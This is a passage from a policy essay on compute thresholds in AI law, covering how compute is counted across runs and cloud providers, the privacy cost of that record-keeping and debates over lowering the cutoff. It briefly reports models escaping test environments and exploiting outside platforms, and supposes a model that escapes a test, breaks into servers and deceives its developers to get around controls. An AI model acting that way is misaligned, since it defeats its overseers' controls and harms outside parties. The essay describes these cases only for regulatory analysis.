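A rule without an end date will therefore outlast the argument from exemption. With a threshold of 10^26, nearly everyone will remain exempt for years, but the claim about where the danger lies could become false within two or three years, and on Anthropic's figures it is already partly false. A legislature can honestly make the argument only for a limited period, and has to make it again with new figures each time it renews the rule.

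## Adding up compute across runs, stages and providers

To apply a compute threshold, someone has to decide which work counts toward the total. Adding up compute from several runs, stages, accounts or providers ("aggregation") can put a model above a threshold that no single piece of work would reach. It can also require records about developers who never come near the threshold.

### Where a training run begins and ends

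Developers seldom train a language model in one continuous run. After pretraining, they fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning. Another model may write some of the training material ("synthetic data"). Before and between these stages, developers run smaller experiments, many of which fail. They also merge the weights of several models into one, or train a model to imitate another ("distillation"). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that such techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

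The choice of what to count can change the total roughly tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The choice can also change which of two models used more compute. GPT-5's final run used less than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included.

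Whether a developer crosses a threshold can also depend on whether compute is counted for each model or across a family of similar models. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9.8×10^24 operations, then uses another 5×10^22 on each of ten versions for different customers. Each version took 9.85×10^24 operations in total, just under the European threshold of 10^25, but the family took 1.03×10^25. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces much of the uncertainty in Europe to the AI Act's lack of a clear definition of a model, which leaves it unclear when a modified model is a new one.

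The European Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly. In its view, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer later does to it, even after release. Under that definition, the ten versions would probably count together.

### The counting rules

Under California's SB 53, a model's total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The provision doesn't mention compute used for synthetic data or failed experiments, so developers have to decide for themselves whether to count it.

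The European guidelines are much more detailed. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out compute used to test the model or to run experiments that only informed its researchers. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only the compute used directly to adjust the model's parameters.

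The guidelines don't bind developers, but the European Commission will base enforcement on them. They let developers estimate compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 8×10^24 might therefore have used as much as 1.04×10^25 and unknowingly crossed the threshold.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, an academic proposal by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), would count more of a developer's own work than the two laws do.

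| Compute used for | SB 53 | European guidelines, for 10^25 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected examples | Not mentioned | Counted | Counted |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted |
| Training the model that another imitates | Not mentioned | Not counted | Counted, unless outsiders released it freely |
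| Training another company's open-weight model, used as a base | Unclear | Counted | Not counted |

The last row matters because companies increasingly build on models that others have published. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share at 85 per cent for the next version, which it built on the same base.

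The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the result, with its own duties under European law, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Cursor's work on Composer 2 used about three times the original training compute, and its work on Composer 2.5 used more than five times, so both were far above the threshold. Smaller modifications can still add up without any company crossing it. If four companies in turn each added a fifth of the original compute to an open model, the total would grow by 80 per cent, but each company's share would be below a third.

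To apply this test, a company has to know how much compute another developer used to train the original model. If it can't find out or estimate this, under the guidelines it instead uses a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't. The second figure is very low, at about 3.3×10^22 operations, or roughly $68,000 of computing at late-2026 prices.

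SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used fixed amounts instead. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The fine-tuning threshold is 30 per cent of the training compute for a base model of 10^26 operations, which is close to the European third, but only 3 per cent for a base model of 10^27. The bill would therefore have covered proportionally much smaller changes to very large models.

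SB 53 leaves a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25. If both amounts count, the result is a frontier model, at 1.1×10^26. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company meets that definition. The most natural reading is that nobody owes any duties for the model, even though it is a frontier model. SB 1047 would not have covered this case either, because its fine-tuning limit applied only to models that were already covered.

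### Counting everything

Casper and colleagues are concerned that developers will exploit a narrow counting rule. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost less than $6 million to develop. It was trained partly to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. The European guidelines would allow developers to make the same omission when counting compute.

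The paper proposes seven principles for counting compute. A developer should count everything a project uses, including discarded versions and experiments. It should leave out open models and datasets that it gets free from others, because their compute is often impossible to trace and everyone has access to their capabilities. Regulators might still count something the same developer released within the previous six months, so that it can't avoid counting a model's compute by publishing the model half-finished. A developer may also exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, since counting that work would discourage it.

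Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates but should justify each estimate and exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor can check. Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, and crossing either one should trigger the rules. Officials should update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Separate triggers would differ from SB 1047, which covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. If the present cost of a run of 10^26 operations halved every two years, it would fall below the $100 million cost threshold around the end of 2028, and the bill would then no longer cover a model trained with that much compute, however capable it was.

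Counting all compute gives developers fewer excuses for leaving some out, but it also effectively lowers the threshold. A developer that divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024 would reach 10^26 operations when its final training runs totalled only about 10^25. A legislature that counted all compute without raising the threshold would therefore cover many more developers. It would also need rules for dividing up the compute used in research that serves several models. Casper and colleagues accept that they can't entirely remove the ambiguity in how to do this.

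The records would also become more intrusive. A company can calculate the compute of a final run from a few numbers, but to count every failed experiment it has to log who ran each one, or at least which project it was for. The paper's exclusion of other people's open models makes the records less intrusive, since a developer doesn't have to obtain records from companies it has no relationship with.

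### The Thomson report

The model report *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes how a developer far below the threshold counted its compute. The legal-information and news company Thomson Reuters built its model on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each stage, it multiplied the number of chips by the time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, a method that the European guidelines recommend. It then added up the stages.

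| Stage | Nvidia B200 chips | Duration | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | 128 | 11.8 days | 2.5×10^23 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 64 | 16 hours | 5.4×10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, in two stages | 208, then 224 | 8.4 days | 1.8×10^23 |
| Other models scoring the answers during reinforcement learning | 32 | 8.4 days | 2.6×10^22 |
| Total | | | 4.6×10^23 |

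The total is less than a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is not subject to the stricter European duties. Their least certain input is efficiency, which they measured on a smaller model and which varied widely in reinforcement learning. Even if every chip had run at its peak speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1×10^23, far below the threshold.

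The sum omits Alibaba's training of the base model, which the European guidelines would include. That model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, a plausible figure, the usual formula gives about 3.7×10^24 operations, and the published sum covers about a ninth of the real total. The conclusion would still hold, because the base model would have needed more than 90 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25.

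The omission matters more for the one-third rule. If the base model took 3.7×10^24, Thomson Reuters added about an eighth of that, too little to make it the model's provider under the guidelines. If it could neither learn nor estimate Alibaba's figure, and the base posed no systemic risk, the substitute limit of 3.3×10^22 would apply. Thomson Reuters used about fourteen times that much, so it would count as the provider. Its status may therefore depend on what it can find out about Alibaba's training run.

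Counting all the compute used in development could make an even larger difference. The final run cost less than $450,000, but Chen and colleagues put the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, outside experts and a good deal of reusable research. If a quarter of that was spent on computing at the same price per operation, the project would have used about 10^25 operations. Much of the research will serve later models too, so it would be unfair to count all of its compute toward this one, but a strict counting rule might bring the company close to the threshold.

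Thomson Reuters chose to publish its figures, but it needed the records to calculate them. The European Commission expects developers whose estimates fall below 10^25 to monitor their compute closely throughout a model's life. A developer can therefore be exempt from the duties above the threshold but still have to count its compute, and it has to disclose some of the records if it wants outsiders to believe the count. The intrusion is slight in this case because the figures reveal nothing about any individual, though they do show the size of the company's cluster and how efficiently it trains, which might interest a competitor.

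### A developer with five cloud providers

Thomson Reuters could add up the compute from its training stages because it knew about all of them. An outsider would find this much harder if the stages took place at different companies, for example if a developer trained a model over 14 months on machines rented wherever they were available and suitable.

| Provider | Work | Why the developer went there | Compute (FLOP) |
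|---|---|---|---|
| A | First part of pretraining | Lowest price | 3.5×10^25 |
| B | Rest of pretraining | A had promised its machines to another customer | 3×10^25 |
| C | Reinforcement learning | Specialised service | 2×10^25 |
| D | Synthetic data | Spare capacity | 1.5×10^25 |
| E | Fine-tuning | The data had to stay in Europe | 1×10^25 |
| Total | | | 1.1×10^26 |

The developer has passed 10^26, but no single provider has supplied even half of that. Nothing about this arrangement is suspicious. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through another company's hosted service for reinforcement learning, according to a Moonshot AI statement reproduced in Willison (2026). Companies with large data centres also rent from one another. For instance, SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

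SB 1047's rules for computing clusters would have missed the total compute of a developer that split its training among several providers and stayed below the threshold at each. The bill would have required a cluster's operator to identify a customer and assess its plans when the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator would have had to repeat the check before each further use of that size and keep records for seven years. AGORA's text of the bill does not require operators to ask what a customer had rented elsewhere. The bill would have limited the personal data involved by letting operators accept a company's contact details instead of an individual's.

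For an outside observer to discover that the developer had crossed the line, several things would have to be in place:

- Each provider would need to verify who the customer was, because the accounts might belong to a parent company, a subsidiary or a contractor.
- A would need to keep its records until E had finished, more than a year later.
- Somebody would need to receive records from all five companies and match them, using a common way of identifying customers.
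- That person would also need to know what each job was for. Five jobs for five separate models should not be added together, and under SB 53 the result here may depend on the synthetic data, without which the total is only 9.5×10^25.

All these records concern jobs below the threshold. The observer cannot collect them for this developer alone, because nobody knows which customers have large accounts elsewhere until someone matches the records. If each provider had 100,000 customers and reported a total for every one, the observer would hold up to 500,000 records to find a single developer.

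If each compute provider checks only its own customers, the state will miss a developer that spreads its work across several providers. To add up that work, the state needs records on people below the threshold, but the argument that a threshold exempts them from surveillance assumes it can do without those records. Banks would face a similar problem if the US $10,000 cash reporting rule required them to combine deposits across the whole banking system. Developers can also split their work on purpose, so the gap left by separate checks is likely to matter most for those with something to hide.

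### Letting developers do the adding

The simplest solution is to make the developer responsible for adding up the total. It knows all its accounts and what each job was for, so no cloud company has to share a customer's records. European law takes this approach, and the European Commission expects a developer to estimate its total before the large pretraining run starts. The developer in the example could then use its five sets of invoices to update the total in a spreadsheet.

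This almost completely resolves the dilemma for honest developers, because they keep the records and the state sees nothing unless it has reason to ask.

As with other self-reporting, the result is hard to check, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that regimes in several jurisdictions rely on self-reported figures. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose would give an auditor something to examine, but a developer can leave an account out of its report. If only developers above the threshold had to file, auditors would also never see the exclusions that kept others below it. Requiring reports from everyone who might plausibly reach the threshold would fix this, but exempt developers would then have to make regular disclosures.

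A duty to add up therefore works better against carelessness and honest confusion, which probably explain most errors, than against concealment.

### Linking records only for the largest customers

A state could instead match records between providers only for customers who had already used a lot of compute at one of them. This works better when there are few providers. If a developer reaches 10^26 operations using five providers, at least one must have supplied a fifth of that, 2×10^25, or more. The state could set a second trigger at that level, about $41 million of compute at late-2026 prices, and ask the other providers only about customers who reached it. In the example, A, B and C would each have supplied enough for the state to ask the other providers about the developer.

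The trigger has to be lower if developers use more providers. With 20 providers, it would be 5×10^24 operations, or about $10 million of compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that a provider set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. These warnings are sensible for tracking a customer's cumulative use at one provider, but none of the five providers in the example would have reached the lower one.

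The more customers fall between the two triggers, the more intrusive the linking would be. According to the same proposal, few are likely to, because most customers use either very little computing or far more than the threshold. This looks doubtful for AI developers, since ten of the 12 known to have reached 10^25 by mid-2025 had not passed 10^26. Still, ten companies are a tiny share of cloud customers. A larger number might qualify by running popular chatbots, without training anything, and the state would have to examine their computing use before excluding them.

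The companies would need to report compute in comparable units, since a chip-hour at one provider may represent much more compute than a chip-hour at another. Heim and colleagues consider standardised and aggregated reporting essential for checking customers across providers, and want the rules to consider customers' privacy. For the second trigger, a provider could report a customer's verified identity and total compute without disclosing separate jobs, but the state would later need more detail to decide which jobs belonged to the same model.

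Linking records only for large customers limits what the state reads but not what providers have to keep. As with an audit of a single named customer, E can answer the state's question only if it has kept records on its customers in general. Aggregation also makes it hard to say how long E should keep them, because both the Californian and the European rules add later improvements to a model's original training total, with no time limit. A provider that deleted its records after two years would protect its customers' privacy better, but a developer that improved one model slowly over three years could then pass the threshold without being detected.

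## Why there is pressure to lower the cutoff

A compute threshold meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training methods improve. If a legislature chose 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would have the same reason to choose 10^25 once a tenth of the compute was enough. Each cut extends surveillance to developers with less money, and there are many more of them.

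A legislature might also lower a threshold because frontier developers are training models with less compute than the threshold, as Anthropic says it did for most of its 2026 models. Covering more of Anthropic's models would mainly give the state more documents about a company it already oversees. This affects privacy differently from lowering the threshold to cover everyone who can reproduce a two-year-old capability, which would give the state new people to watch.

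### A treaty with a much lower line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, so he thinks even one developer exceeding the ceiling may be too many.

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

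At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on clusters makes the ban hard to break in secret. But they need only 18 days to perform 10^22, so a university group with two eight-chip servers could reach the monitored range. If the group added a third server, it would have to move its machines or open them to inspection.

The effective threshold would be even lower for cloud customers, because a cautious provider would allow for the possibility that their chips ran at peak speed. At late-2026 prices, a threshold of 10^26 would require the provider to look closely only at customers who had spent at least about $83 million. A threshold of 10^22 would lower that to about $8,300, which a doctoral student might spend.

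Even so, nearly every computer user would be exempt, because an ordinary home computer is much less powerful than a single H100. So MIRI could make the argument from exemption almost as easily as California can.

The treaty also restricts research that would make training more efficient, because such research would soon make any fixed ceiling too high. This relieves the pressure to lower the cutoff, but governments would have to watch researchers, some of whom own no large cluster. A proposal called Plan A would instead let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. The forum post by backslashN argues that if training a frontier model now takes fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than expected under that plan, and backslashN suspects that they may already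 be close to that point.

A capability can become less dangerous over time, which weakens the argument for lowering the cutoff. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous when attackers get it before defenders do. Two years later, defenders will have used similar models to find and repair many of the same flaws, so a threshold lowered to keep covering that capability would address a smaller danger. The danger falls more slowly for biological weapons, because stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment takes years.

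### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to this whole approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that a government that keeps enforcing them will need increasingly intrusive methods. They would rather build resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the technology, such as better software security.

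The MIRI treaty is hard to defend against this objection. If the earlier estimates of progress are right, a capability that costs $205 million to train today will cost about $2 million in three and a half to four years. A government could monitor the companies able to spend $205 million with a small office, but it would need something like a tax authority for computing to monitor everyone able to spend $2 million.

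Defenders of the treaty can accept all this and still think the intrusion is worthwhile. Resilience is a sensible policy if society can survive some failures and learn from them. But if one uncontrolled system could kill everybody, as MIRI believes, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, and almost any amount of monitoring seems justified. So the disagreement is mostly about how bad the worst case is and how likely it is, which can't be settled by setting a compute threshold.

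The objection is much weaker against a rule that only requires large companies to test their models and publish the results. Such a rule isn't meant to stop anyone else from acquiring the same capability, so enforcing it doesn't require finding them.

### Anthropic's framework

The most prominent American proposal for a lower threshold is of this milder kind. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and intended mainly for the US federal government, would cover a developer only if it trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The year before, Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company had regarded that threshold as a starting point.

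The money tests greatly affect who is covered. A billion dollars would pay for about 48 training runs of 10^25 operations at late-2026 prices, so a company with little revenue could train a model at the threshold about every eight days without meeting the spending test. The framework also adjusts the $500 million for inflation, unlike the American cash-reporting rule.

Anthropic's framework also differs from SB 53 in counting only revenue from AI, whereas SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. Saudi Aramco, one of the 12 developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, almost all of it from oil. It would easily meet SB 53's revenue threshold but might well fall short of the framework's.

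Developers above the cutoff would have heavier duties than under SB 53. They would have to publish a risk report every six months and regularly give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. The framework also sets out ways for a government agency, or a court at the agency's request, to stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had broken the rules or its models posed too great a risk.

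Most of this is information about the developer, but some of the duties would reach its users and staff. Under the framework, covered developers would be expected to monitor for "distillation attacks", in which someone sends a model many requests to train another model on its answers. The framework would also set up channels for reporting these attacks to the agency and to other developers. To detect one, a developer has to look at who is sending unusual numbers of requests and what they ask. Defending against "insider threats" also involves watching employees. Lowering the threshold would extend these practices to more companies, although many of them probably do some of this already for commercial reasons.

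Anthropic expects its threshold to go out of date. It acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may come to need fewer operations to train, and suggests that a capability-based test might then make sense. An agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

### Sacks's objection

Anthropic's staff turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that *Politico* published the draft on 16 October 2026. David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked it almost immediately in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but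 that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his further arguments that the proposed threshold is about a hundred times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ operations he associates with leading models, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. In August, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks had accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules so strict that only it could easily follow them.

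How much of this is right depends on whether the draft kept the money tests. 24/7 Wall St. says the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, but that doesn't settle who would owe the duties, because SB 53 also defines a frontier model by compute alone but reserves its main duties for large developers. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This suggests that the money tests survived, though Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted.

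If the threshold's other conditions did survive, most start-ups would stay outside it however cheap training becomes. If they didn't, Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more companies over time, but probably wrong about how quickly. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 would mean at most 60 developers, far short of most of Silicon Valley. But by 2033 a run of that size might cost only about $2 million, and a threshold with no other condition would then cover a large number of ordinary technology companies.

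Even with the money tests, some companies that people call start-ups would be covered. Cursor, for example, was founded in 2022, and its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025. Its Composer 2 model is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives roughly 6×10^24 operations. Cursor's own share of the training, about three times as large, would be 1.8×10^25. Cursor would therefore probably meet both tests. A company with a billion dollars in revenue can afford to write a risk report, but the cost would weigh more on Cursor than on Google, so Sacks's point about competition has some merit.

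The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is more doubtful. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about half that, and Anthropic says that some of its models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26. Those models used less than ten times as much compute as a 10^25 threshold. Sacks may be right about the largest undisclosed runs, but a threshold based on them would not cover Anthropic.

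On 4 December McCandlish said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This is relevant to the charge of regulatory capture, though IT之家 doesn't present it as a reply to Sacks. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, a larger share of its models falls between 10^25 and 10^26, so the change would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than its competitors' models.

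That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic wants to burden OpenAI or Google, but not to Sacks, who is worried about smaller firms. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports on its models, so extending the duty to more of them adds little work, whereas a company that crosses the line for the first time has to set up everything it needs to comply. The money tests are a much better reply to Sacks because they exempt small firms altogether.

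AI safety advocates attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) shows the company on the defensive over its reputation for putting safety first. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

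The two criticisms are compatible, because a bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of the most dangerous ones. Similarly, light requirements for 60 companies may intrude less on privacy than heavy requirements for six.

### California's recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has gone further than Anthropic. In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems acting out of control, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November he released a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

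Its recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. It could limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that news coverage such as LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) led with. The baseline standards matter more than the shutdown power for the argument from exemption, because a duty on every AI developer has no threshold and so exempts nobody who trains a model.

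When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The legislature made a similar prediction in the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

How much privacy would be lost depends on what the standards require. A rule that every developer must test its product before selling it is like an ordinary safety rule for toys or ladders. The state can enforce it without keeping a register of everyone who might build one, and would not need to count training operations. But independent verification at every stage of training requires someone outside the company to know when each run starts. Applied to every developer, that would reach much further than SB 53 does. The recommendations are not law, and the legislature may well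 reserve the heavier duties for larger companies.

The governor's office justifies the new measures by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. McCandlish similarly cites the Hugging Face incident to argue for a lower threshold. But SB 53's definitions suggest that the law might not have covered such incidents even without the compute threshold.

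The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the "critical safety incidents" that the law requires developers to report. If someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

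Suppose a model trained with 10^27 operations escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries. The developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, or removing it, would not change that. Anthropic's framework drops the law's injury requirement for stolen model weights but keeps it for loss of control, so it might miss the same break-in.

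Widening the definition of an incident would fix this without covering any new developers, and California's recommendations propose expanding incident reporting. The legislature could make a similarly modest change for models below the compute threshold by requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving them, which SB 53 already encourages. This would bring in most of Anthropic's 2026 models, assuming the company has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations.

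### How SB 53 was narrowed

The pressure doesn't all run towards wider coverage. Legislators narrowed SB 53 considerably before they passed it in September 2025, in order to answer its opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, which include these:

| | Earlier version | Version before the committee in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
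| Models below the compute threshold | Some covered | Excluded |
| Who could change the definition of a covered developer | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, after a yearly report |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Several counted only if they caused harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

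The change to the definition of an incident caused some of the damage that people now blame on the compute threshold. The change gets less attention, perhaps because a number like 10^26 is easier to argue about than the wording of a subsection.

Removing the Attorney General's power matters more for the future of the threshold. An official who can change a definition by regulation can respond quickly to a new danger, but can also extend monitoring to thousands of people without a vote. The opponents of SB 53 had good reason to dislike that power, and anyone concerned about privacy has the same reason. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would again let regulators change the definition. One of its criteria is training compute above 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

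Under SB 53 as passed, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The act requires the department to consider, among other things, comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry and academics, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Its list of factors doesn't include the privacy of the people whose records might be needed for that verification.

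The review could in principle recommend a higher threshold. But if Congress adopted 10^25, the instruction to consider federal thresholds would be a reason to recommend a lower one. If the legislature does nothing, the present threshold stays, since the law has no expiry date. That protects small developers from a hasty cut, but it also means that nobody has to justify continuing to cover developers above the threshold.

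### Whether the threshold can only fall

The harm from a threshold that is too high is easier to see than the harm from one that is too low. If the threshold is too high, sooner or later a model below it does something alarming, with a date and a victim that journalists can report, and the law's critics can point to that model. A threshold that is too low produces no such incident. If lowering it led cloud companies to examine another 5,000 customers, each customer might lose an hour and some confidential information about its work, and hardly any would think it worth hiring a lobbyist.

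A lowered threshold is also hard to raise again, because its supporters can credit it if no further incident occurs and argue that it is still too high if one does. An official who proposed raising it would take the blame for the next accident and get little thanks from the companies no longer under surveillance.

The politics of 2026 fits this pattern. Mowshowitz writes that the balance of power over risk thresholds has shifted, partly because safety advocates can now point to real cases such as Hugging Face. He means thresholds for how much harm counts as catastrophic, not for FLOP, but the same incidents put pressure on both. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit the harm threshold, although Anthropic had taken it directly from Californian law.

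The record so far shows much less one-sided pressure to lower the cutoff than the theory predicts. The American compute threshold was 10^26 in October 2023 and is still 10^26 in the state laws of December 2026. Since 2023, the federal government has revoked the order that introduced the threshold, Newsom has vetoed SB 1047, and California's legislators have raised the revenue test fivefold. No American legislature has yet lowered the compute threshold. In Europe, where the threshold is already 10^25, an overstretched regulator has a reason to raise it because a growing number of models exceed it.

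Industry opposition has been effective because the costs to a covered developer are large and easy to see. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists five business groups that opposed SB 53 outright or demanded amendments. But these groups were defending developers, whose interests only sometimes match those of cloud customers. A cloud company may oppose a duty to collect customers' details because it's expensive, as an industry group did with the 2024 US identity-check proposal, then drop its opposition once it can pass on the cost or meet the duty with software.

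Nobody spoke up for users in the autumn of 2026. Cimino counted four main criticisms of Anthropic's draft, concerning state law, the power to block models, the level of risk, and updates. Sacks also raised competition and cost. Neither listed privacy, although the underlying framework would have developers watch their users for distillation.

The threshold will therefore not necessarily fall. Companies will resist duties that they have to pay for, but fewer people will oppose widening records about other people, and that opposition is likely to weaken after a serious incident.

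### Large companies or everyone

Proposals to "lower the threshold" differ so much in their other conditions that the phrase is nearly useless without them.

| Law or proposal | Compute line | Cost of a run at the line, late 2026 | Other condition on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, main duties | 10^26 | $205 million | More than $500 million in revenue of any kind |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | $20.5 million | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending |
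| MIRI treaty, ban | 10^24 | $2 million | None |
| MIRI treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | $20,500 | None |
| California's baseline standards | None | Not applicable | None; all AI companies |

Anthropic's proposal would lower the cutoff to 10^25 for companies with $500 million in AI revenue. This would add many models and perhaps a handful of developers, which a regulator could identify from published accounts, so the argument from exemption would be about as strong as before. The MIRI treaty would lower the cutoff to 10^22 for everyone. That would require records on universities, small firms and some individuals, whom a regulator could not find by looking for wealthy companies.

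A legislature can lower the compute threshold without removing the revenue condition, but a later legislature could amend that condition separately. California raised its revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million under pressure from industry, and could lower it again after an accident at a small company. If the compute threshold had already fallen to 10^25 operations and training had become ten times cheaper, deleting the revenue condition would extend the law to any company with $2 million to spend on a training run.

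## Threshold designs that could preserve the exemption

A threshold measured only in operations exempts small developers as long as training stays expensive. A legislature that wants the exemption to last has four main options. It can add a condition on the developer's finances, tie the threshold to the largest training runs, test what a model can do instead of counting operations, or set rules for changing the threshold later.

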